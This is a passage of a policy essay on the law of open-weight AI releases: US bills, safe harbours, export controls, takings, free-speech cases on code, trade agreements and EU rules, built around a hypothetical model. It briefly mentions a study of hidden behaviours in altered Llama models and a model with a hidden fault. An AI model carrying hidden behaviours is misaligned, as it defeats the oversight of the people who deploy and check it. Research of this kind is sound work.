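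An order from the Secretary could keep Wren's weights private if it came before Monday, but by Tuesday it could only stop the company from distributing Wren, not retrieve the copies people had downloaded. An emergency power is therefore much weaker for open models than for closed ones, unless officials learn about the danger before the release. The July bill gives them some chance of learning in time, because it would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to have a licensed verifier with continuing access to their records. The verifier would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Secretary. The requirement wouldn't cover smaller companies, so one of them could publish a dangerous model before any verifier had seen it.

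The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also sets out how verifiers should weigh the danger. A developer's precautions are adequate if they ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. By the same comparison, publishing Wren immediately was a mistake at a 10% chance of danger but worthwhile at 1%, so the verifier's answer would depend heavily on an estimate of that chance.

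The bill deals with marginal risk less clearly. It counts a model's help with a weapon only if that help "is not publicly available". If people could already get the same help from Kimi K3, Wren's maker could argue that Wren added nothing. But a separate exclusion, for information anyone can find elsewhere, applies only if the information comes from "a source other than a foundation model". Under that clause, Wren's maker could cite a textbook but not Kimi K3. Legislators should choose one approach. Ignoring other models would stop companies from using each release to justify the next, but it would also block models that added almost no risk.

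The July bill would also limit the government, because its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models offline in 2026 without such a law. Under the bill, the department would have had to make the required finding and defend it.

### Anthropic's own draft

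In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk, so the figures alone can't explain why safety advocates disliked Anthropic's draft so much more.

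Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called Anthropic’s draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than under existing law. A new law can have that effect if it replaces broad powers with a narrow one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic had agreed to revise the draft.

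Critics accused Anthropic in July of wanting too much control over releases and in October of wanting too little. A company can consistently support tests that its open competitors would find hard to pass while resisting a broad federal power to block its own models. But that combination would also suit Anthropic commercially, so legislators have reason to judge its proposals by their likely effects.

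### Would the SAFE draft require permission to publish?

Opponents of the SAFE AI Act say that a company would need the government's permission to publish a model. Its sponsors describe something milder. Rep. Sara Jacobs promises "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, says companies should be able to show that they have "done their homework" before their systems are widely used.

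According to Hashim and colleagues, the plan includes the emergency authority and would also have government evaluators test models before a company deployed them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

On that account, the MONITOR Act fits the opponents' description better. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on December 3, according to Targeted News Service, and it would create a licensing system in which no covered release could go ahead without approval. The SAFE draft combines compulsory testing with a veto, but in practice the difference could be small. If Wren's maker has to wait a year for the evaluators, it is no freer than if it were waiting for a licence. A deadline would distinguish the SAFE draft from licensing. The law could let the company publish after, say, 60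 days unless the Secretary had objected, and let the Secretary extend the period once by giving reasons.

The opponents are wrong about the form of the SAFE draft but partly right about its effect, which some supporters consider its main advantage. A veto that officials can use only after a release is almost useless against open weights, so any law that aims to stop a dangerous release has to make the developer wait before publishing.

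Unlike Gold's rule, the draft would also cover models that a company keeps for its own staff.

Its timetable is harder to defend. The Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, testing would start in July 2028. If recent trends continue, people will be able to download a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra about a year before that. The executive branch is moving faster, at least on audits. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

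### Who answers for a modified model?

A company might sell Wren as a service for six months and then decide to post the weights, which changes the danger even though the model is the same. The July FRONTIER bill lists the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if it calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The company would then have to publish a new transparency report, with its risk assessments, before or when it posted the weights, so the public might not have time to act on the information before the release.

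Modifications by other people are a harder case. The July bill counts the computing power used for the original training together with that used for later fine-tuning. Modifying a very large model could therefore produce another frontier model, even if the modification itself took little computing power. A frontier developer must have "trained, or initiated the training of" such a model, and it is less clear whether the person who made the modification would qualify. If so, a student who downloaded a large enough model, fine-tuned it and posted the result would have to report on its catastrophic risks.

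The 2025 bill is broader. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system for use in commerce, and its definition of deployment includes any access outside the developer's custody. A hospital that adapted a covered model for its own doctors would probably not be deploying it, but it might be if it shared the adapted model with a second hospital. Anysphere might also be deploying a model when it sells one built on Moonshot's, if the original was large enough to be covered.

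These definitions would cover anyone who removes a model's safeguards and posts the result, which is the modification most worth preventing. But they would also cover many harmless modifications, and people who remove safeguards are the most likely to post anonymously. A better rule would depend on the modification's effect, and could require a new assessment when a developer removes safeguards or adds a dangerous ability, but not when it teaches the model Swedish. The July bill would leave the criteria to regulators, who would have 180 days to write them.

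### Safe harbours

A government can also make developers careful by letting victims sue them. The SAFE draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. With an open model, it can be hard to say whose action it was. Suppose a delivery company fine-tunes Wren badly and gives it control of some accounts, and Wren empties a customer's bank account. Wren's maker may never have heard of the delivery company. If the maker is still liable, publishing Wren makes it responsible for the carelessness of thousands of strangers.

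A safe harbour would limit that exposure by protecting a company from certain lawsuits if it has taken specified precautions. The RISE Act, for example, would protect companies from some lawsuits over professionals' use of AI if they published documentation. A safe harbour for open weights could require Wren's maker to test an altered copy, publish the results and warn users about known faults. If the maker did all of this, the delivery company would be liable for its own modification. The maker would lose the protection if it hid a bad result.

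This has an advantage over licensing because a developer doesn't need to wait for an official's approval. A developer in doubt could publish and take the legal risk, or do the tests and gain certainty. Small developers might value that certainty most, since one lawsuit could ruin them.

However, the value of a safe harbour depends on the precautions it requires. If legislators required little, companies would get immunity just for completing paperwork. Judging by Paskov and colleagues' review, few current releases would qualify if the law required good tests.

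Liability also works poorly for catastrophes. If Wren helped cause $20 billion in damage and its maker was worth $500 million, the victims could recover at most 2.5% of their losses. The company would have no financial reason to worry about the other 97.5%. Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized losses, but a government that wants to prevent the largest ones has to act before publication. Safe harbours therefore better suit the many models whose worst likely effects a company could pay for.

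### What export controls can reach

The United States also requires companies to get an export licence from the Commerce Department before they send certain goods, software or technical information to particular countries or people. These rules generally don't apply to information that a company has published for anyone to use and pass on.

In January 2025, the Biden administration extended export controls to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. So a developer could have needed a licence to send a powerful model's weights to one foreign customer, but not to post them publicly. In May 2025, just before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was dropping the rule.

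Congress could remove the oddity by requiring an export licence for publication itself. That would be a permission rule run by a different office, which would still have to stop a release before the first upload, as the history of encryption shows. In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting messages, when the government treated strong encryption as a weapon under its export rules. Copies soon left the country. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and closed the case in 1996 without bringing charges, and people abroad kept using the program.

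Once a model's weights are public, export controls can still restrict the chips its developer needs to train the next model, and unpublished weights that somebody might otherwise sell or steal. But they may also have unwanted effects. American controls, for example, may have given Moonshot more reason to publish Kimi K3 by leaving it short of chips.

Sanctions on a developer don't necessarily stop a release either. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, which restricts what American companies may send to it. Zhipu later published GLM-5.3, which led the open models on Epoch AI's hacking index.

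Separate powers cover foreign technology entering the country. In June 2024, the Commerce Department barred the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software to Americans, and then from sending updates to existing customers. Customers could lawfully keep the program, but antivirus software soon loses its value without updates. A similar order could end Alibaba's sales in the United States, but because a model stays useful without updates, the Qwen models on Airbnb's servers would keep answering guests unless the order also bound Airbnb.

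### If foreign models remain available

The usual argument against national limits is that people will download a foreign model instead. This is convincing when the restricted model is already weaker than foreign ones. If Congress had stopped Meta from publishing Muse Spark Open, people could have used Kimi K3, which is stronger. The ban would mainly have sent more Americans to Chinese developers, which is what the House chairmen fear.

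The argument is much weaker for a model that is more capable than any already available for download. Suppose again that publishing Wren would add $500,000 a year to the expected cost of attacks on a group of hospitals. If the government blocks Wren and a foreign company publishes an equal model five months later, the block has avoided about $208,000 in expected damage and given the hospitals five months to fix their systems. Even a temporary benefit can be worth having, especially when the possible harm is much larger than in this example.

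At present, a government power to block releases would affect few American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic already keep private the models whose publication would add most to the danger, and the American companies that publish their models are mostly behind Moonshot and Zhipu. The power would matter more if a start-up that publishes everything caught up with the leaders, or if one of the leaders changed its policy. It would guard against those events more than it would reduce the misuse of models people can already download.

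Supporters of limits reply that even when the developer is abroad, the government can regulate companies at home. It could forbid American hosts to run a model, order Hugging Face and GitHub to remove it, or bar businesses from using it. This would greatly reduce ordinary use, because companies with offices, customers and lawyers would mostly obey.

A rule for hosts would be least effective against offenders who make abuse imagery, because they already run their models at home. It could be more effective against people who want to attack networks with the largest models. Kimi K3 is far too big for an ordinary computer, so an attacker without the right equipment would have to pay a host to run it. An American host could check the customer's identity and watch for misuse. A foreign host might do neither, but it could be slower, more expensive or more likely to cheat its customers.

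A complete ban on hosting would also take the model away from the people who examine it. The tenants' charity could no longer rent a copy for its tests, and a university might have to get the files from an unofficial source, where someone is more likely to have tampered with them. Requiring hosts to know their customers would keep more of the benefits than a ban, and criminals would have about the same alternatives either way.

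The government also has some influence over foreign developers that want American customers. Moonshot, for instance, wants contracts that give it a share of what American cloud companies earn from Kimi K3. Congress could make outside testing before release a condition of such contracts, and Moonshot would risk losing that income if it released a model without the testing. A developer that earned nothing in the United States could ignore the condition and post its weights.

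## Could a government lawfully require or forbid publication?

In the United States, Congress could probably require companies to publish models that they haven't yet trained, but it might have to compensate them for models they already own. Congress could probably also forbid a dangerous release if the law were narrow and let the company challenge it in court quickly. Both predictions are uncertain because courts haven't ruled on either kind of law or on whether a model's weights count as speech.

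### When the government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Information is a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors don't know it and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of a closed model fit this definition well.

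Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency test data before it could sell its pesticides. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed that trade secrets in this data would stay confidential. Congress then let the agency publish data on health and safety. The Supreme Court held that publishing trade secrets submitted in those years could be a taking, because Monsanto had relied on the guarantee. Data submitted after 1978 had no such protection, because Monsanto knew the new rules and chose to give up secrecy in return for permission to sell. Even for the protected data, Monsanto could seek compensation but could not block the law.

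A law requiring publication would therefore be legally safer if it covered only models trained after it passes. If it also covered existing models, Wren's maker might claim compensation from the government for the roughly $250 million that immediate publication would cost it.

Even a law limited to future models could fail. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected a rule that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop if they wanted to sell the rest. It held that permission to sell an ordinary product is not a special benefit that the government can exchange for someone's property. It distinguished Monsanto's case by noting that raisins "are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." A court would have to decide whether Wren is an ordinary product, like raisins, or a dangerous one, like pesticides. The government could win by showing that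 Wren is dangerous, but that evidence would also be a reason not to publish the weights.

A good public purpose may not be enough either. Massachusetts once required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand, which the state could then publish. In 2002, a federal appeals court held that this would take the companies' recipes without compensation.

Courts usually weigh the owner's loss, the purpose of the government's action, and whether the owner could reasonably have expected to keep the secret. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, notes that specific technical details are easier to defend as trade secrets than general descriptions. Weights are about as specific as technical information can be, so companies would have a much stronger trade secret claim against a duty to publish them than against California's AB 2013, which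 requires only a summary of training data.

### xAI's case against California

Elon Musk's xAI is challenging AB 2013 as a taking of its trade secrets and a violation of its freedom of speech. It sued on December 29, 2025, posted a short summary of its training data the next day, and asked a federal court to suspend the law during the case. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on March 4, 2026.

He found the trade-secret claim too abstract. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI argued that differences between companies' datasets matter commercially, but it did not allege that its own datasets or cleaning methods were distinctive. If a law required Wren's maker to publish the model's weights, the company could avoid this problem because no other company has the same weights.

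The speech claim came closer to succeeding. The First Amendment protects free speech and also limits the government's power to make people speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests for compulsory disclosure.

| Test | Where courts apply it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what someone says | A compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it; few laws pass |
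| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | A substantial interest that the law directly advances, with no more regulation than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commerce | A reasonable link to a substantial interest and no undue burden; most laws pass |

Bernal thought AB 2013 probably regulated commercial speech, because the summaries help people compare AI products. He suggested the summaries might be factual and uncontroversial, but he applied the *Central Hudson* test because the Supreme Court has used *Zauderer* only in cases about misleading advertising. Under *Central Hudson*, he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, which was not enough to suspend the law.

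The remaining dispute is partly about why the public needs the information. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes the judge as saying that "consumer curiosity" alone is generally not a good enough reason, but he left open whether California could prove a better one. On appeal, xAI argues that he relied on speculation about what the state might prove later, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). California replies that people can use the summaries to judge where a system's biases and limitations come from. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group, supports the state in *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built*.

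The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and AB 2013 remained in force, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so even a ruling for California would leave xAI's main claims undecided.

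Earlier rulings suggest that a state can more easily demand facts than judgements. The Ninth Circuit allowed a city to require warnings about radiation from mobile phones, but it blocked a law that made social media companies report how they handle hate speech and misinformation. In November 2026, it ruled on California's climate disclosure laws, which business groups had challenged under the First Amendment. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that companies must disclose emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but that the court temporarily blocked requirements to report other indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk.

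If courts keep drawing that distinction, California's SB 53 may be more vulnerable than AB 2013 to a free-speech challenge, because it requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks. It is less vulnerable to a trade-secret challenge, because companies can redact their trade secrets.

Publishing Wren's weights wouldn't make its developer express a view on anything controversial. But under the *Central Hudson* test, a court could ask why the state needs to require publication when it could let auditors examine the weights in private. Requiring publication would be hard to justify if the state only wanted to check for bias. The state would have a stronger case if it also wanted to promote competition or allow private use.

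### Do trade agreements protect the code?

Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, forbids each country to require access to source code owned by someone from another member country as a condition of selling or using the software (Global Affairs Canada, *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*). The ban also covers algorithms expressed in the source code.

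The United States could therefore make OpenAI publish its code without breaking this clause, but Mexico could not. The clause also bars the United States from demanding the code of Cohere, a Canadian developer. It doesn't protect Moonshot, a Chinese developer, because China is not a member.

The ban probably doesn't cover weights. The agreement defines an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem or obtaining a result. In Wren, programmers wrote those steps in the inference code, while the weights are numbers that the code uses. A company could argue that the code does nothing useful without the weights, so the two together express the algorithm. But the wording better fits the reading that excludes weights, because the algorithm must appear in the source code. The ban much more clearly covers a duty to publish training or inference code.

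Brookings' *Trade in a digital interoperability era* treats how far the clause limits AI regulation as an open question. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* lists an interpretation or side letter on source code and model weights as one possible result of the current USMCA review.

The clause lets regulators and courts obtain code for a specific investigation, inspection or legal proceeding, provided they protect it from unauthorised disclosure. That covers a confidential examination but not publication. The agreement also has exceptions, including ones for protecting public morals, health and national security. A government relying on the health exception would have to show that publication was necessary, which would be difficult if a private inspection could serve the same purpose.

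Public Citizen's *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review* (2025) objects that officials may need to see the code before they can justify an investigation, and that the clause can hinder independent audits. *Comments on USMCA Review* (2025), from the industry group CCIA, replies that the agreement's digital rules have proved flexible and that other countries have copied many of them. But the copies differ. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, protects only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. The EU-UK agreement leaves competition authorities free to demand source code as a remedy.

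Breaking one of these clauses wouldn't make an American statute invalid. Canada or Mexico could bring a dispute and eventually retaliate against American exports, but a company could not use the USMCA to get an American court to strike down the law.

### What if the weights contain someone else's work?

Models sometimes memorise parts of their training text. In 2025, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had memorised some books almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel. If Wren had done the same, a law requiring its developer to publish the weights might also force the developer to distribute copies of a novel without permission.

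Courts disagree about whether weights can be copies in this sense. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of German song lyrics because users could retrieve them with simple prompts. That month, a High Court judge in London ruled that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because it did not store them. Both were first-instance rulings, and the facts differed, so a court could accept both and ask how much of a work a particular model has memorised.

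American rulings that training is fair use don't settle whether publishing a model is lawful, because a company may be allowed to train on a book but not to distribute copies of it. Congress could protect companies from copyright claims when it forces them to publish, but authors might then ask the government for compensation. A state could not change copyright law. In 2022, a federal judge struck down a Maryland law that required publishers to offer libraries licences for e-books, because it conflicted with federal copyright law. A state law that made companies license their code to everybody could fail for the same reason.

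Personal data raises a similar problem in Europe. In December 2024, the EU's data protection authorities advised that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To treat it as anonymous, its developer must show that people are very unlikely to extract the data, either from the model itself or by asking it questions. If Wren could repeat a patient's address, its developer could filter the address out of answers in its own service, but not in downloaded copies. A duty to publish would need to exempt such models or let the developer remove the data first.

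### Which duties would be easier to defend?

A government has a stronger legal case for requiring publication when it makes this a condition of something a company has no right to receive, such as a grant to train a model. In 2013, the Supreme Court struck down a rule that organisations receiving money to fight AIDS had to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule applied beyond the work the government was funding. By analogy, a grant to train one model could require the company to publish that model, but probably not all its others.

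Public bodies can also ask for the right to publish a model's weights when they buy it. The agreement is fair because the company can refuse or charge more. The USMCA's digital trade chapter doesn't apply to government procurement, so a Mexican ministry could include such a term in a contract with an American company.

The government could also offer legal immunity. The RISE Act would protect companies from some lawsuits in return for publishing documentation, and Congress could offer wider protection in return for publishing weights. A company has no constitutional right to such immunity, so this bargain looks more like Monsanto's than the raisin growers'. But OpenAI and Anthropic could decline all three arrangements and keep their best models closed.

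A competition court can force a company to share information, but only after finding that it broke the law. In 2004, the European Commission ordered Microsoft to give competitors the information their servers needed to work properly with Windows, and an EU court upheld the order in 2007. In September 2025, an American judge who had found that Google illegally maintained its monopoly in internet search ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors.

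Neither order made the company publish its source code. A court could order an AI company to license its weights if a violation justified it, but merely having the best model is not a violation. Such an order would probably benefit competitors with money and computers, so the tenants' charity might still be unable to examine the model.

### The encryption cases

Anyone who wants to forbid publication must address court rulings on encryption from the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and export rules required him to get a licence before publishing its source code online. In 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel ruled that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another and that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on speech. The system set no firm deadline for officials and no clear limits on their discretion, and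 applicants could not get a court to review a refusal.

The Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Bernstein* is not a binding precedent, though people often cite it as if it had settled the matter. The court withdrew the ruling so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they reached a decision.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a stronger precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The appeals court for his region held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that the government has more freedom to regulate code than ordinary writing because code makes computers do things. The government must still show that the danger is real and that the rule doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary.

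A restriction can pass that test. In 2001, another federal appeals court upheld an order barring a hacker magazine from posting a program that broke DVD copy protection. The judges accepted that the program was speech but held that the order targeted what the program did.

### Are weights speech?

Rozenshtein argues in Lawfare that these rulings should not extend to weights, because people use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights only instruct machines. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* calls the free-speech objection to California's SB 1047 weak, although its writers disagreed about whether the bill was good policy.

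EFF, a digital-rights group that fought the encryption rules in court, disagrees, arguing that limits on access to AI models raise the same concerns as the old limits on encryption. Researchers also exchange weights to share discoveries, as they did when they published the altered Llama models from the study of hidden behaviours. People use models to write, so a ban on Wren could limit what they say with it. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, argues that the Constitution protects many chatbot answers. He notes that the first court to face the question declined to decide it at an early stage, and the case then settled.

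Rozenshtein has the better argument about the weights themselves, because hardly anyone learns an idea by reading them. The case for protection is stronger when a researcher publishes weights so that others can study a finding. A court could protect such a release without giving companies a general right to publish any model.

If model weights are speech, the government needs a good reason to forbid or compel their publication. If they are not, both rules become easier to defend under the First Amendment, and a company's best remaining objection to compulsory publication is that it takes the company's property.

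### Licensing with safeguards

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, October 2026) proposes that any system for licensing weights include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is sensible for legislators because the protections may help the system survive if a court later decides that weights are speech, and will have limited arbitrary decisions even if the court decides they are not.

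The Supreme Court has set requirements for systems that license speech. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court required the board, within a short, fixed time, to either license the film or go to court, where the board had to prove that the film was unlawful. Later cases added that officials must follow clear standards.

Under those rules, a licensing bill such as the MONITOR Act would need a deadline and a precise definition of danger. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has some of these protections, since its provisional orders expire after 45 days. But the company would have to challenge an order in court, whereas *Freedman* requires the government to start the case.

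These safeguards would leave the government less time than it may need. Testing Wren's knowledge of biology could take longer than a court would allow a censor to spend on a film. Congress could begin the review period when the company first submits the model for testing, before the company is ready to publish it. The government would also need evidence specific to Wren. If Kimi K3 already gives people the same abilities, officials would struggle to show that keeping Wren private prevents much harm.

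A judge can block even protected speech if it is dangerous enough. In 1979, a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the order was lawful.

### Do officials already have the power?

Without a new law, a president may also lack the authority to block a release, because executive officials can use only the powers that Congress has given them. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* argued in 2026 that the White House had no specific authority to block a model's deployment. The White House's leverage over Anthropic came from the company's wish to avoid worse relations with the government.

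The administration later used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models offline, although EFF says the order itself barred only foreign nationals from using them. According to EFF, other models with similar hacking abilities faced only voluntary testing. If officials singled out Anthropic to punish its public positions, the order violated the First Amendment whether or not weights are speech. EFF suspects they did, but says the order may instead have been a misguided security measure.

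Courts may also read old statutes narrowly. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under a 1977 law on economic emergencies. *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* (Del Terzo, 2026) suggests that the decision could limit executive power well beyond trade. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

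The same 1977 law is a doubtful basis for banning Chinese models, because it exempts "informational materials" from the president's powers. Federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. Congress later passed a law aimed at TikTok, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025 because the app could send data to China. That reason doesn't apply to a copy of Qwen running on an American server with no connection to Alibaba. Congress would need another reason, such as evidence of a hidden fault in the model.

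### How the EU would judge both rules

European courts would ask similar questions but rely more on a single test of proportionality. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property, the freedom to run a business and freedom of expression. A law may limit these rights for a legitimate public purpose if it goes no further than necessary.

The EU's trade-secrets directive expressly allows laws that, in the public interest, require companies to reveal trade secrets to the public or to officials, so secrecy alone would not invalidate a duty to publish. But the AI Act already lets the Commission examine closed models in confidence. A company could argue that these examinations are enough to check safety, and the EU would have to explain what publication adds.

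The EU has clearer authority than the White House to act against a release. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model when necessary. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. For an open-weight model, the Commission would have to act before publication.
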